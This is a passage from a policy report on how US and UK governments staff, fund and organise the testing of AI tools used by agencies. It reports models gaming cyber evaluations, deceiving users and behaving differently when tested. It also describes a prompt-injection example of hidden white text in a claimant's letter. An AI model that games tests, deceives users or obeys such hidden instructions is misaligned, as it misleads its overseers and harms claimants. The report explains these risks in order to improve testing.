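- a method for measuring the cost of old systems moved from January to autumn 2026;
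- work on digital leadership in departments moved from June to December 2026.

DSIT blamed reorganisations and the time it took to find staff and money. It also said the government had improved its system for buying AI, which by then gave departments access to 598 suppliers.

DSIT counted the recommendation on skills as complete once it sent the committee an update on May 11. The committee evidently wanted more, because its chair wrote again in June. The reply from DSIT's top official relied partly on a plan that was still "forthcoming" in July (Mian, 2026).

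In its May 11 letter, which Beyond The Vote also summarises, DSIT says it wants departments to rely less on contractors and build up their own staff. It says the Treasury and Cabinet Office would have to use their controls and "where necessary, strengthen mandates" to achieve this. So the department responsible for digital government can't make other departments hire the people they need.

Central oversight of spending is tighter. PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding* (2025) reported that the two bodies were checking whether departments spent money meant for cyber security and old systems on something else, and departments must now report results every six months. Nothing comparable seems to exist for AI tests. The committee has also continued to press government on buying skills. In June 2026 it complained that government still hadn't stated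 what share of its commercial staff were digital experts, according to Beyond The Vote (2026).

### The case for testing by sector and use

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society, thinks UK AISI has been testing the wrong thing, or at least too little of the right one. It interviewed dozens of people who work on AI evaluation or on safety in other industries. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), it argued that tests of a model can't establish whether a product built on it is safe, for three reasons:

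1. Developers can game the tests, by training on the questions or choosing which tests to use.
2. Small changes to a product can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably, so the version that UK AISI tests may differ from the one people use.
3. Safety depends on where and how people use a system. A drug regulator knows roughly who will take a medicine and why, but a general-purpose model could end up almost anywhere.

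It therefore recommended that UK AISI work with sector regulators on tests for particular uses. One suggestion was to study AI tools that the government was piloting, such as Redbox, and how they affected the officials who used them. It also called for new laws giving UK AISI and regulators the power to access models and the power to block unsafe releases. UK AISI still has neither power.

UK AISI concentrated on frontier models because it chose to work on the risks with the greatest potential for harm, areas where government has special expertise (such as national security), and problems that others weren't already working on. It also regarded the most capable systems as the best guide to where AI was heading.

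The two positions are mostly about different harms, so they conflict less than they appear to. The danger from a model that can help someone make a chemical weapon depends little on which department has bought a licence, but the harm from a model that misreads medical evidence depends almost entirely on what the department does with the answer. The positions differ mainly on whether UK AISI should use scarce staff on the second kind of problem. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to support procurement, but they warn against overstretching its technical staff and don't think it should lead the use of AI in the public sector.

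The Ada Lovelace Institute's plan depends on sector regulators, which leaves a gap for government departments. There is a regulator for medicines but no obvious equivalent for decisions about benefits. Britain's data protection and equality regulators cover parts of the problem, but neither exists to check whether a tool reads disability claims correctly, so someone in the benefits department would still have to do that.

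### How this differs from the American system

Both the United Kingdom and the United States leave it to the body that will use an AI system to evaluate it in its context of use. The United States makes much more of this evaluation compulsory through OMB's rules for high-impact AI, although agencies' own officials can waive them. The United Kingdom has no general rule requiring departments to test AI.

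UK AISI has more money and influence than CAISI, but its work does not extend to procurement. GSA appears to test models less deeply, judging by its public descriptions, but it shows the results to the agencies choosing between them. A small American agency can therefore look up a model's scores on USAi before trying it, while a small British department has to rely on whatever UK AISI has published, which may be about the model's hacking ability.

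## Are there enough skilled evaluators, and what does each arrangement cost?

CAISI is the obvious core for a central evaluation service in the United States, and it had about $15 million to spend in 2026. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer also counts $5 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government technology. That is half of a two-year, $10 million loan. The appropriation is the same size as the one for 2024. FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response* reported that two members of Congress had asked for another $10 million and didn't get it.

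UK AISI has far more resources. DSIT (2025) planned to give it £66 million in 2025–26 and £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30. UK AISI's *About* page lists more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If this covers four years, it will raise UK AISI's annual budget by half.

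Published comparisons of the two budgets differ. Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while ABC News puts it at about eight times. Neither outlet explains its calculation, but the difference probably depends mostly on whether the loan is counted in CAISI's budget. In late October, Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gave £120 million as $161 million. At that rate, £66 million is about $89 million, or 5.9 times CAISI's $15 million with the loan, and £60 million is about $80 million, or eight times its $10 million without the loan.

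Neither budget is a measure of what it costs to test the AI that agencies buy. UK AISI does hardly any of this testing, and it spends part of its budget on AI safety research, including more than £15 million in grants.

### What Congress might add

The US House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Authorising money only permits Congress to spend it, so CAISI would still depend on each year's appropriation. Transformer reports that $20 million is the most a House procedural rule currently allows the bill to authorise, so the figure has little to do with what testing costs.

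Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year when the House science committee considered the bill in June 2026. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, would have supported the change, according to FedScoop. Obernolte withdrew the proposal, conceding that nobody could yet say exactly how much CAISI needs, and the committee unanimously approved the bill with the lower amount. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a separate draft, the Great American AI Act, would provide $300 million over three years, or $100 million a year.

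CAISI would also face a limit on hiring. The June draft of the House bill lets the Commerce Secretary appoint at most 15 technical experts outside the usual civil service rules, with pay up to the vice president's salary of a little under $300,000. CAISI could hire other people on ordinary terms. Obernolte proposed removing the cap and then withdrew that amendment too. Fifteen well-paid experts might be enough to test the most advanced models as they come out, but they probably couldn't serve every large agency as well.

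### How many testers do agencies have?

There doesn't seem to be a public count of the people in US agencies who can test an AI system, and the indirect evidence isn't encouraging. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) described a "critical gap" because agencies had no standard process for evaluating AI systems before deployment. In March 2025 GSA closed 18F, its team of technologists who helped other agencies build and buy software. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has listed federal workforce management as a high-risk area since 2001, partly because of skills gaps.

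The US Tech Force, which the government launched in December 2025 to bring in technical talent, had hired just 10 people by late May 2026, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). President Trump then ordered the government's personnel office to hire more cyber specialists through it. New programmes often start slowly, so the number may be much higher by now, but most of the recruits will presumably work on something other than testing AI.

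British departments have a similar problem, judging by the National Audit Office's 2023 survey.

A central body can struggle with staffing too. ABC News reports that staff have left CAISI, that its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and that the replacement resigned after a few months. An agency that had given up its own testers to rely on CAISI would have had reason to worry about its testing during that time.

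### What agencies save by sharing

A central service saves money on work that every agency would otherwise repeat, most clearly test design. Writing a good chemistry test costs the same whether one agency uses it or 24 do. Sharing one team also means fewer copies of the questions that could leak to developers.

Limiting computing can also save a lot of money, at least for some tests. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* examined AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks in many steps using software tools. The researchers varied the limit on how many tokens (chunks of text, a rough measure of computing used) an agent could use on each task. Agents solved about 8% of UK AISI's cybersecurity tasks only with a limit of 10 million tokens or more. No model completed one simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, until testers allowed at least 30 million.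 A team that stops its tests early to save money will therefore tend to underestimate what a model can do.

Suppose testers run 100 such tasks five times each, with 50 million tokens per run, at an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens. One round costs $125,000. If 24 agencies each repeat it, they spend a total of $3 million to get the same information.

The benefits agency would save much less on its claims tool. On HealthBench, which tests how well models handle health questions, every model in the study stopped improving within its usual token allowance. The researchers found that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code it has just written. The claims tool has few ways to check its summary of a doctor's letter, so the agency could probably test that part of the tool cheaply.

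A shared service also needs fewer access agreements. Developers voluntarily let CAISI and UK AISI test models before release, and negotiating the same terms with two dozen agencies would make more work for everyone. Each additional party with access would also increase the risk of an unreleased model leaking.

Some specialists would not have enough work at any single agency. If each of 24 agencies needs a chemical weapons expert for two weeks a year, that adds up to 48 weeks, or roughly one full-time job. A central service can hire that person, while an agency on its own would have to find a consultant or skip the test.

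### A worked example

The following illustrative figures are based on 24 agencies, the number of large federal agencies that must by law have a chief financial officer, and a cost of $300,000 a year per tester, including overheads.

If each agency relies on in-house testing and employs six testers, the yearly cost is:

24 × 6 × $300,000 = $43.2 million

If a central team of 40 does the shared work and each agency keeps two testers for its own uses, the cost is:

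(40 + 24 × 2) × $300,000 = $26.4 million

The central arrangement saves $16.8 million, or 39%. It also needs 88 skilled people instead of 144, which may matter more than the savings if such people are hard to hire at any salary. But the central team alone would cost $12 million, more than CAISI's appropriation for 2026.

The saving comes from replacing 96 agency testers, four from each agency, with 40 central ones. Different assumptions can reverse this result. In each row below, one assumption changes and the rest stay the same.

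| Assumption | Value in the example | In-house testing becomes cheaper if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Testers an agency needs when there is no central team | 6 | 3 or fewer |
| Testers an agency keeps when there is a central team | 2 | 5 or more |
| Size of the central team | 40 | more than 96 |
| Number of agencies | 24 | fewer than 10 |
| Yearly cost of a central tester | $300,000 | more than $720,000 |
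| Yearly cost of an agency tester | $300,000 | less than $125,000 |

The central service could pay its people twice as much as the agencies do and still cost less. The weakest assumption is that two people in each agency can handle everything the central team doesn't. OMB's testing duties apply to each high-impact use separately, and an agency with dozens of such uses could easily have enough work for five testers. If every agency needed five, the central arrangement would cost $48 million and the government would be better off without it.

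The assumption of six testers per agency may also be too high. An agency with one modest chatbot may need only one or two, and a government of such agencies could do without a central team. Three testers in each agency would cost less ($21.6 million in total), but they probably couldn't do the same work as six, or as two backed by a specialist team.

None of this comes close to the savings that GSA advertised. In its 2024 announcement of a $10 million award to CAISI, GSA predicted that a centralised testing resource would save the government "billions of dollars", but didn't explain how. The savings can't come from testers' pay, since the whole in-house bill in this example is $43.2 million a year. They would have to come from preventing failed projects through better testing, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of that.

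### What a queue costs

The example also leaves out waiting. When every agency depends on one service, an agency's test has to wait behind everyone else's.

The simplest model of a queue assumes that requests arrive at random, that the time each test takes varies at random around an average, and that one team handles requests in order. The average time from request to result is then:

time in months = 1 ÷ (tests the service can finish per month − tests that arrive per month)

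Suppose the service can finish 10 tests a month. If 8 requests arrive a month, a test takes an average of 1 ÷ (10 − 8), or half a month, from request to result. If 9.5 arrive, it takes 1 ÷ (10 − 9.5), or two months. An increase in demand of about a fifth therefore quadruples the delay. Testing takes only about three days in both cases, and the rest is waiting. On average, 4 tests are waiting or under way in the first case and 19 in the second.

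A central service has to pay for spare capacity to return results quickly, which reduces the money it saves. With 9.5 requests a month, a service that could finish 12 would return results in 12 days on average, but its team would be idle about a fifth of the time. A budget office that sees this may well cut the team until everyone is busy, and the queue would then grow very quickly.

The same model also strongly supports sharing. Splitting the service into 24 teams, each with a twenty-fourth of the capacity and of the 8 requests, raises the average time from half a month to 12 months, because an idle team in one agency can't help with another's backlog. That exaggerates the benefit of sharing, since an agency can plan its own tests and drop the unimportant ones. But it does mean that in-house teams also need a lot of slack, and the government has to pay for that slack in all 24 agencies.

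Real requests would arrive in clusters, because when a developer updates a popular model, every agency that uses it will want to retest its systems in the same week. The draft rule pauses a benefits triage service after a model change, so if a British department had to send its retests to a central service with a two-month queue, claimants would lose the triage service for two months. Backlogs in the central validation of encryption products have been much longer than that.

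Agencies could avoid some of the wait by accepting existing results. All 24 agencies can use the same model evaluation, so the central service only has to do it once. But a use-context evaluation serves only one agency, and 24 of them would fill the queue. The central service therefore has a good reason to leave use-context evaluations to the agencies if it wants to stay quick.

### Why agencies might need testers anyway

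An agency with no testers of its own can make little use of a central service's results. Suppose the service reports that a model invents facts in 2% of its summaries. Whether that is good enough for disability claims depends on which documents the testers used and what they counted as an invented fact. A made-up middle initial and a made-up diagnosis might each count as one error. An official who has never built a test may not think to ask about these choices, and the only expert involved will then be the vendor's.

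The agency also needs someone who can challenge the vendor. If a contractor decides under GSA's clause that an update isn't worth reporting, the agency can dispute that only by running its own test before and after the update and showing that the results differ. OMB also expects agencies to watch vendors' tests, which is of little use if the observer can't tell whether a test is rigged.

Testers whose job has shrunk to reading another body's reports will also get worse at testing, because they no longer practise it. The good ones will look for better work, and the central service is an obvious place to find it. The agency would then have trouble reversing its decision, because it takes an experienced tester to recognise another when hiring.

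Keeping two testers in each agency only partly solves this. If each has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the other, an agency has a 4% chance of losing both. Across 24 agencies, that means about one agency a year loses its whole testing staff. With six testers, the chance of losing all of them in a year is less than one in 10,000. (The 20% is a guess, and resignations tend to come in clusters, so the true risk for small teams could be higher.)

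The counterargument is that 24 weak teams are worse than one good one. A weak team can do harm as well as waste money on salaries. For example, it might test a model's hacking ability with a small token allowance, get a low score and report that the model is harmless. Officials who trust that report are worse off than if they knew the model hadn't been properly tested.

The reply is convincing for tests of dangerous capabilities, which are difficult, expensive and the same for everyone, but much less so for the claims tool. A competent analyst who sits near the caseworkers could find most of the tool's important problems without being one of the country's best evaluators. Using a rare specialist for that work would be a waste, and the agency couldn't hire one anyway.

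Moving staff between CAISI and the agencies could preserve skills in both. The Action Plan includes a scheme to lend AI specialists to agencies, and the House bill would require a yearly report on CAISI's talent gaps, with recommendations on borrowing staff from other agencies. A tester from the benefits agency who spent a year at CAISI would learn how to read a central report and whom to call about it, but might never return to the agency.

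### Can automated evaluation ease the shortage?

Software already runs and marks many tests, and an agency can use UK AISI's Inspect program for free. This reduces the work of running a test, but it helps less with deciding whether to believe the result, which in 2024 could take UK AISI longer than running the tests.

Checking is at least as important now. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating here means, roughly, that a model gets credit for a task without doing it the way the testers intended. An unchecked score could therefore be too high because of cheating or too low because of a small token allowance. To find out, someone who understands hacking well enough to recognise a shortcut has to read the records.

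Many automated tests also use a second model to mark the answers, so testers have to find out how reliable the marker is. UK AISI's *Science of Evaluations* page lists a statistical method for doing this, along with work on analysing the full record of what an agent did during a test. Better tools of this kind should let one evaluator check many more results. A central team can build them once and give them to every agency, and an agency's two testers might then do the work of four. In the worked example, that would strengthen the case for a central team that supplies tools while agencies do the testing.

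For the claims tool, though, much of the work is in establishing the right answers. The benefits agency would need experienced caseworkers to review a set of old claims carefully. At half an hour each, 1,000 claims would take 500 hours, or about three months of one person's time. A model could suggest answers, but grading the tool against them would be unwise because the model and the tool might both misread the same scanned letter. Managers will be reluctant to give up a caseworker for three months, but the agency wouldn't have to outbid AI companies for caseworkers, because those companies aren't trying to hire them.

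## What can a central test not tell an agency about its own use?

Suppose a central service runs a sound test of a fraud flag, a program that marks benefit claims as suspicious. The service finds that the flag catches 95% of fraudulent claims and clears 95% of honest ones. Two agencies buy the flag because of that result. At the first agency, 10% of claims are fraudulent, compared with 0.5% at the second.

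| In every 100,000 claims | First agency | Second agency |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 10,000 | 500 |
| Fraudulent claims the flag catches | 9,500 | 475 |
| Honest claims the flag marks by mistake | 4,500 | 4,975 |
| Share of flags that are right | 68% | 9% |

The central score is correct for both agencies, but the second has so few fraudsters that wrong flags on honest people far outnumber correct flags. If a caseworker needs an hour to check each flag, the first agency spends about an hour and a half for each fraud it finds, and the second spends eleven and a half. The second agency checks about ten honest people for every fraudster it finds. For half of its flags to be right, it would need a tool that clears about 99.5% of honest claims.

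Real fraud rates can be fairly low. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records a minister saying in October that benefit fraud stood at 2.2%. The minister didn't specify whether this was a share of claims or of money. If it was a share of claims, about 30% of this flag's alerts would be right.

An agency that knows its own fraud rate can work this out from the central score:

share of flags that are right = (fraud rate × share of fraud caught) ÷ share of all claims flagged

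So a low fraud rate alone is a weak argument for in-house testing. But the formula only helps if the flag still catches 95% of fraud and clears 95% of honest claims on the agency's own cases, and there is good evidence that scores like these can vary a lot from place to place.

### Why a score can change in a new place

The best-documented example is a model sold to hospitals by Epic Systems, a large US supplier of medical records software. Every 15 minutes, it scored each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues checked it against 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021).

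Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 on a common measure of accuracy, which is the chance that the model ranks a patient with sepsis above a patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5, and at Michigan the model scored 0.63. It missed 67% of sepsis cases despite raising an alert in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were right.

Much of this gap may have come from the definition of sepsis. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated each one from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official one and left out the tool's scores from after a clinician had acted. A warning that late is useless but still raises the tool's measured accuracy. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis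 wasn't wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently.

The same model's scores also varied by location, ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than a coin toss) to 0.83 in other hospitals' tests, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and found an average score of 0.65, with almost none of the variation between sites due to chance.

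Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. It beat the old version in all four, with scores from 0.82 to 0.92, so Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 were reasonably accurate this time.

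A hospital still couldn't have set the model up from those scores alone. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to raise an alert at a risk score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could wait until 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients.

The health system with the best accuracy score didn't have the most reliable alerts, either. MetroHealth in Cleveland scored 0.92, and 20% of its alerts were right. Oregon Health & Science University scored 0.85, but 26% of its alerts were right because sepsis was more than three times as common among its patients, the same effect as in the fraud example.

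Some of the differences came from the hospitals and the testers' counting methods rather than the model. The model can't make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count, so a patient who develops sepsis before the laboratory returns one gets no useful warning. This was true of about 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases and 10% of Emory's. At Emory, the model scored 0.90 when Wong, Currey and colleagues counted each visit once, and 0.76 when they counted every prediction made during the visit.

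These are statistical models built for a single task, and a large language model may well perform better on unfamiliar records. But it wouldn't remove differences in how common a problem is, how quickly a laboratory works, or what counts as a correct answer.

### Instructions, connected tools and updates

Staff who use a chatbot decide its purpose each time they type a prompt. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large public health service, gives its staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and lets them use both with patient information. In January 2026, the department's inspector general (VA OIG), an internal watchdog, warned of a possible risk to patients in *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It published a full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026),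 in June.

The inspectors interviewed managers, read policies and went through 135 prompts (written instructions to the tool) that staff had shared in an app. Of these, 79 were clinical, mostly for drafting medical notes. Nobody at VA was centrally checking the prompts or the tools' output from them. This is a serious omission, because the wording of a prompt can affect how often a model makes things up. A central service would have tested the model with its own prompts, so VA would have learned little about the ones its doctors and nurses were using.

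VA did recognise the risk in a similar tool, Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes. VA classed it as high-impact AI, so OMB's rules required testing before deployment. It didn't class the chat tools that way, even though staff were using them for much the same job. VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. VA OIG rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that can end up in a patient's record.

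An outside study of AI-written clinical notes, which VA OIG cites, illustrates why an agency has to consider how serious errors are as well as how often they occur. The AI invented material at a rate of 1.5% and left out relevant material at a rate of 3.5%. The study rated 44% of the inventions but only 17% of the omissions as major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. Major errors of the two kinds were therefore about equally common, at 0.6% to 0.7% each. The benefits agency might treat omissions as more serious, because a summary that leaves out one specialist's letter could cause a disability claim to fail.

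The review is stronger evidence that VA wasn't looking for errors than that errors were common. The inspectors didn't measure the chat tools' accuracy and reported no case of patient harm. They searched VA's patient-safety system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. That isn't reassuring, because the system had no category for AI and VA couldn't tell which notes AI had helped to write. VA was much better placed than any central body to study these uses, but it hadn't done so. It has since promised rules for clinical use of the chat tools, including tests before deployment, by April 2027.

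The tools were also changing. Neither could search the web when the inspectors examined them, and VA later reported that Copilot Chat now can. Web access may fix some out-of-date answers, but it can also lead the tool to pages with bad medical advice. A test of the earlier version, however thorough, would not measure either effect.

Permissions can change in the same way. If the vendor later lets the claims tool close incomplete claims as well as write summaries, a mistake that a caseworker would have caught could reach a claimant directly.

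### How people use the output

The closest public parallel to a test of the claims tool comes from the Home Office, the British interior ministry, which in 2024 piloted a language-model tool that summarises asylum interviews. Transcripts of these interviews can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared decision-makers who had the tool with colleagues in the same two units who didn't, over two phases of eight weeks. Staff logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

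Staff with the tool got through transcripts 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32%. Reviewers sampled decisions from both groups and found similar quality. In a survey answered by 26 users, 77% said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% said they contained the right amount of information. Some staff saved little time because the summaries didn't show where in the transcript each fact came from, a problem that no benchmark of the underlying model would have revealed.

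The main weakness of the Home Office pilot is that it provides almost no evidence about whether a busy official would notice a bad summary. Specialists checked every summary before a decision-maker saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. This was sensible because real asylum claims were at stake, but nobody is likely to check every summary first after a full launch. The units also weren't chosen to be representative, and staff reported their own times.

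The Home Office recommended a full evaluation after deployment. When asked about error rates in April 2026, a minister still gave the pilot's figures and said that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Task Force had reviewed and agreed the methods, according to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) reports that the tool went into full use the same month. The group, which campaigns on digital rights, argues that this use may be unlawful because a summary can omit facts that matter to the decision, a risk that the pilot had screened out.

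People can also trust a system too little. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* describes a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop AI that could fly in air combat with little human help. Test pilots could override the AI, and they often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. Testing the software without pilots would not have shown this. It is hard to find comparably detailed accounts of US civilian agencies testing their own AI tools with their own staff.

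### A real fraud flag

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has tested a model that flags possible fraud on live cases. The model scores requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, and sends the riskiest to staff. DWP mixes in other requests as a control, and doesn't tell staff the risk score or that the model made the referral. This keeps staff's trust or distrust of the model from affecting their decisions, which makes the result more reliable than if they could see the flag.

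DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) found that, in the year to March 2025, flagged requests were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as requests in a random sample. The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but those flags were only 0.58 times as likely to be right. The older group therefore got more than 2.8 times as many false flags per request. People who weren't UK nationals were referred at 2.27 times the rate of UK nationals, and their flags were right about equally often, so they got more than twice as many false flags per request.

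DWP couldn't run the same check for race or sex because too few of the people it flagged had answered the optional equality questions. A central tester would have had even less data. DWP judged concerns about discrimination to be minimal and kept using the model, but decided to retrain it.

False flags do fairly little harm here, because an honest person whom the model flags typically waits one extra day for an advance that averages about £570. One day can matter a great deal to someone with no money for food, but a flag that froze a disability payment for six weeks would do far more harm, even if the model were equally accurate.

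The model's benefits have also been small. In three years it led staff to reject about 7,000 requests and directly saved less than £5 million (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). DWP wouldn't confirm whether that figure accounts for the model's cost. A model's flags can be nearly three times better than chance and still be hardly worth having if other controls stop most of the fraud. DWP is now testing another model to choose ongoing Universal Credit claims for review, IBTimes UK reported in November (*DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, 2026). DWP will need a new test for that use, since someone whose circumstances have changed may look nothing like someone who invents a claim to get an advance.

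### What agencies are unlikely to find

So far the evidence supports the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that safety depends on use. But some of the most dangerous flaws are in the model itself, so they are present in every agency that uses it. Two examples are a tendency to deceive users and susceptibility to prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions that someone has hidden in a document it was only meant to read. A claimant could add a line of white text to a medical letter, instructing the tool to describe the evidence as overwhelming. The caseworker wouldn't see the line, but the tool would process it with the rest of the letter.

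An agency is badly placed to find flaws like these, partly because it has limited access and skill, and partly because it runs too few tests. Suppose a model deceives its user in one run out of 10,000. An agency that tests 1,000 cases has less than a 10% chance of seeing this even once, and if it does, the tester may dismiss it as a glitch. A central team that makes 30,000 runs has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. More runs won't help much if the model recognises the test and doesn't deceive anyone during it, but an agency with fewer runs and less skill would do no better.

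When a flaw comes from an agency's own work, the agency's testers can often find it with a few hundred of the right cases, while central testers need a great many runs. If the claims tool misreads 2% of the agency's claims because of an old form, a test on 200 randomly chosen claims has a 98% chance of including at least one of these errors. A central team without a copy of that form could run a million tests and never see the error.

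Even for hidden instructions, a central test can't fully measure an agency's risk. If a central service finds that an attack works 1% of the time, and each attempt is independent, someone who can submit 100 documents has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The harm depends on the tool's permissions and on whether anyone reads the original documents, which the agency knows and the central service usually doesn't.

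### Who should look for which flaws

The central service should usually look for flaws that would remain if a different agency used the same model. Someone has to look for the other flaws at the agency where the system is in use.

| Flaw | Better placed to find it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Helps users build weapons or break into computers | Central service | The tests need rare experts, and the results apply everywhere |
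| Deceives users or conceals what it did | Central service | Rare behaviour takes many runs and skilled testers to find |
| Obeys instructions hidden in documents | Central service for how often, agency for the consequences | The damage depends on the tool's permissions |
| Retrieves the wrong person's file | Agency, with the vendor | The fault usually lies in the records or access settings |
| Misreads the agency's forms or rules | Agency | It has the forms and knows the right answers |
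| Raises too many false alarms | Agency | The number depends on how common the problem is among its cases |
| Works worse for some groups of people | Both | Some bias is in the model, and some appears only in live cases |
| Staff trust it too much or too little | Agency | This takes real staff with a real workload |
| Gets worse after an update | Both | The centre can repeat general tests once, and each agency its own |

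An agency can be better placed to find a flaw and still miss it, as happened with VA's chat tools. Huang (2022), in *Creating an AI Testbed for Government*, argued for a federal testbed but called a standard scheme for every model and all its uses "an extremely challenging goal". A central service can still help with methods in the agency's rows, as the Evaluation Task Force did for the Home Office.

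Bias is the hardest row to assign. A central team could discover that a model writes less sympathetic summaries about people with foreign names, and every agency would benefit from knowing that. But DWP's problem with older claimants came to light only because the department could see which live requests its staff had rejected, and no central test of the model would have included those decisions.

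Each model update needs central testing first, then agency testing. A central service can repeat its general tests as soon as a developer releases a new version and warn agencies about anything that has got worse. The benefits agency can then rerun a few hundred old claims whose right answers it already knows. If a developer changes the model without notice, neither test will happen in time, so the agency should also rerun its cases on a schedule. The Federation of American Scientists notes that there is no consensus on how often to do this. For a tool that summarises letters, a monthly run would be cheap, and an unannounced change would affect no more than about a month's claims before the agency tested for it.

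## Which testers are more independent?

The tester best placed to find a flaw may still have reasons not to report it. The office that wants the system may push for a pass in time for the launch, the vendor may push for a good score to show other customers, and political leaders may push for a result that suits their policy, or for no public result at all.

In-house testers are usually least independent of the office that wants the system, because they share a boss with it. A central body avoids most of that pressure but may be less independent of political leaders, who need to control only one small office to control the results. Neither arrangement clearly makes testers more independent of vendors.

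### The office that wants the system

Suppose the head of the benefits agency has promised to clear a backlog by spring, and the agency's testers find that the claims tool omits psychiatric evidence from one in 30 summaries. Without anyone ordering a cover-up, a manager can ask for another round of tests on cleaner files, reclassify the omissions as minor, or promise a fix after launch. Any of these might be reasonable, but everyone making the decision wants the tool in service.

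The Pentagon had the same problem with weapons. In 1983 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) testified that officials weren't giving test results enough weight, partly because a programme was a national priority or special interests influenced them. According to GAO's *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation*, the data sheets that the Pentagon sent to Congress still left out test results and known weaknesses, four years after an earlier GAO report on them.

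That September, Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), with an office separate from the people who develop and buy weapons. GAO later explained that Congress was responding to reports of conflicts of interest among those people, which had led to inadequate tests and to new weapons that performed poorly. Pentagon leaders and the defence industry had objected vehemently, according to the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?*

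The office mostly oversees tests that others run. Each military service has its own test organisation, which tests weapons under realistic combat conditions. The director approves the test plans for major weapons, watches the tests and writes a separate report, which by law goes directly to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. A major weapon can't enter full-scale production until the director has reported. The manufacturer's employees can't take part in the test, except in jobs they would also do in wartime.

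The law also gives the director some political protection. Under *10 USC 139*, the President appoints the director with the Senate's consent and "without regard to political affiliation". The President can remove the director at any time but must tell both houses of Congress why.

There is some evidence that this works. GAO studied 13 weapon systems in the 1990s and concluded that the office's oversight had made testing more realistic and more thorough. POGO's *Independent Weapons Testing Comes Under Fire, Again* credits the office with helping to identify important deficiencies in the P-8A Poseidon, a Navy patrol aircraft. (POGO is a watchdog group that strongly supports the office.)

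A similar arrangement for AI would let the benefits agency keep its testers, who know the forms and the caseworkers. An outside official would remove much of the pressure by approving their test plan and reporting on the results to someone the agency's head can't overrule.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant work that the law didn't require, and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programmes properly.

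The cut left the director with the same legal duties and reporting line but about half the staff. The law requires the director to have "sufficient professional staff" but sets no number, so Hegseth could halve the office without asking Congress to change the law. The effect on weapons may take years to appear, because soldiers may be the first to discover a fault that the smaller office missed.

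### Independent review inside agencies

OMB's rules for civilian AI have never gone as far as the Pentagon's. But OMB's 2024 memorandum, M-24-10, made independent evaluation a separate requirement for AI that affected rights or safety. The Chief AI Officer, an agency AI oversight board or an existing test office had to review the impact assessment and the results of real-world testing. The reviewer had to check that the system worked as intended and that its benefits outweighed its risks. The agency had to include this review in its process for releasing or overseeing systems.

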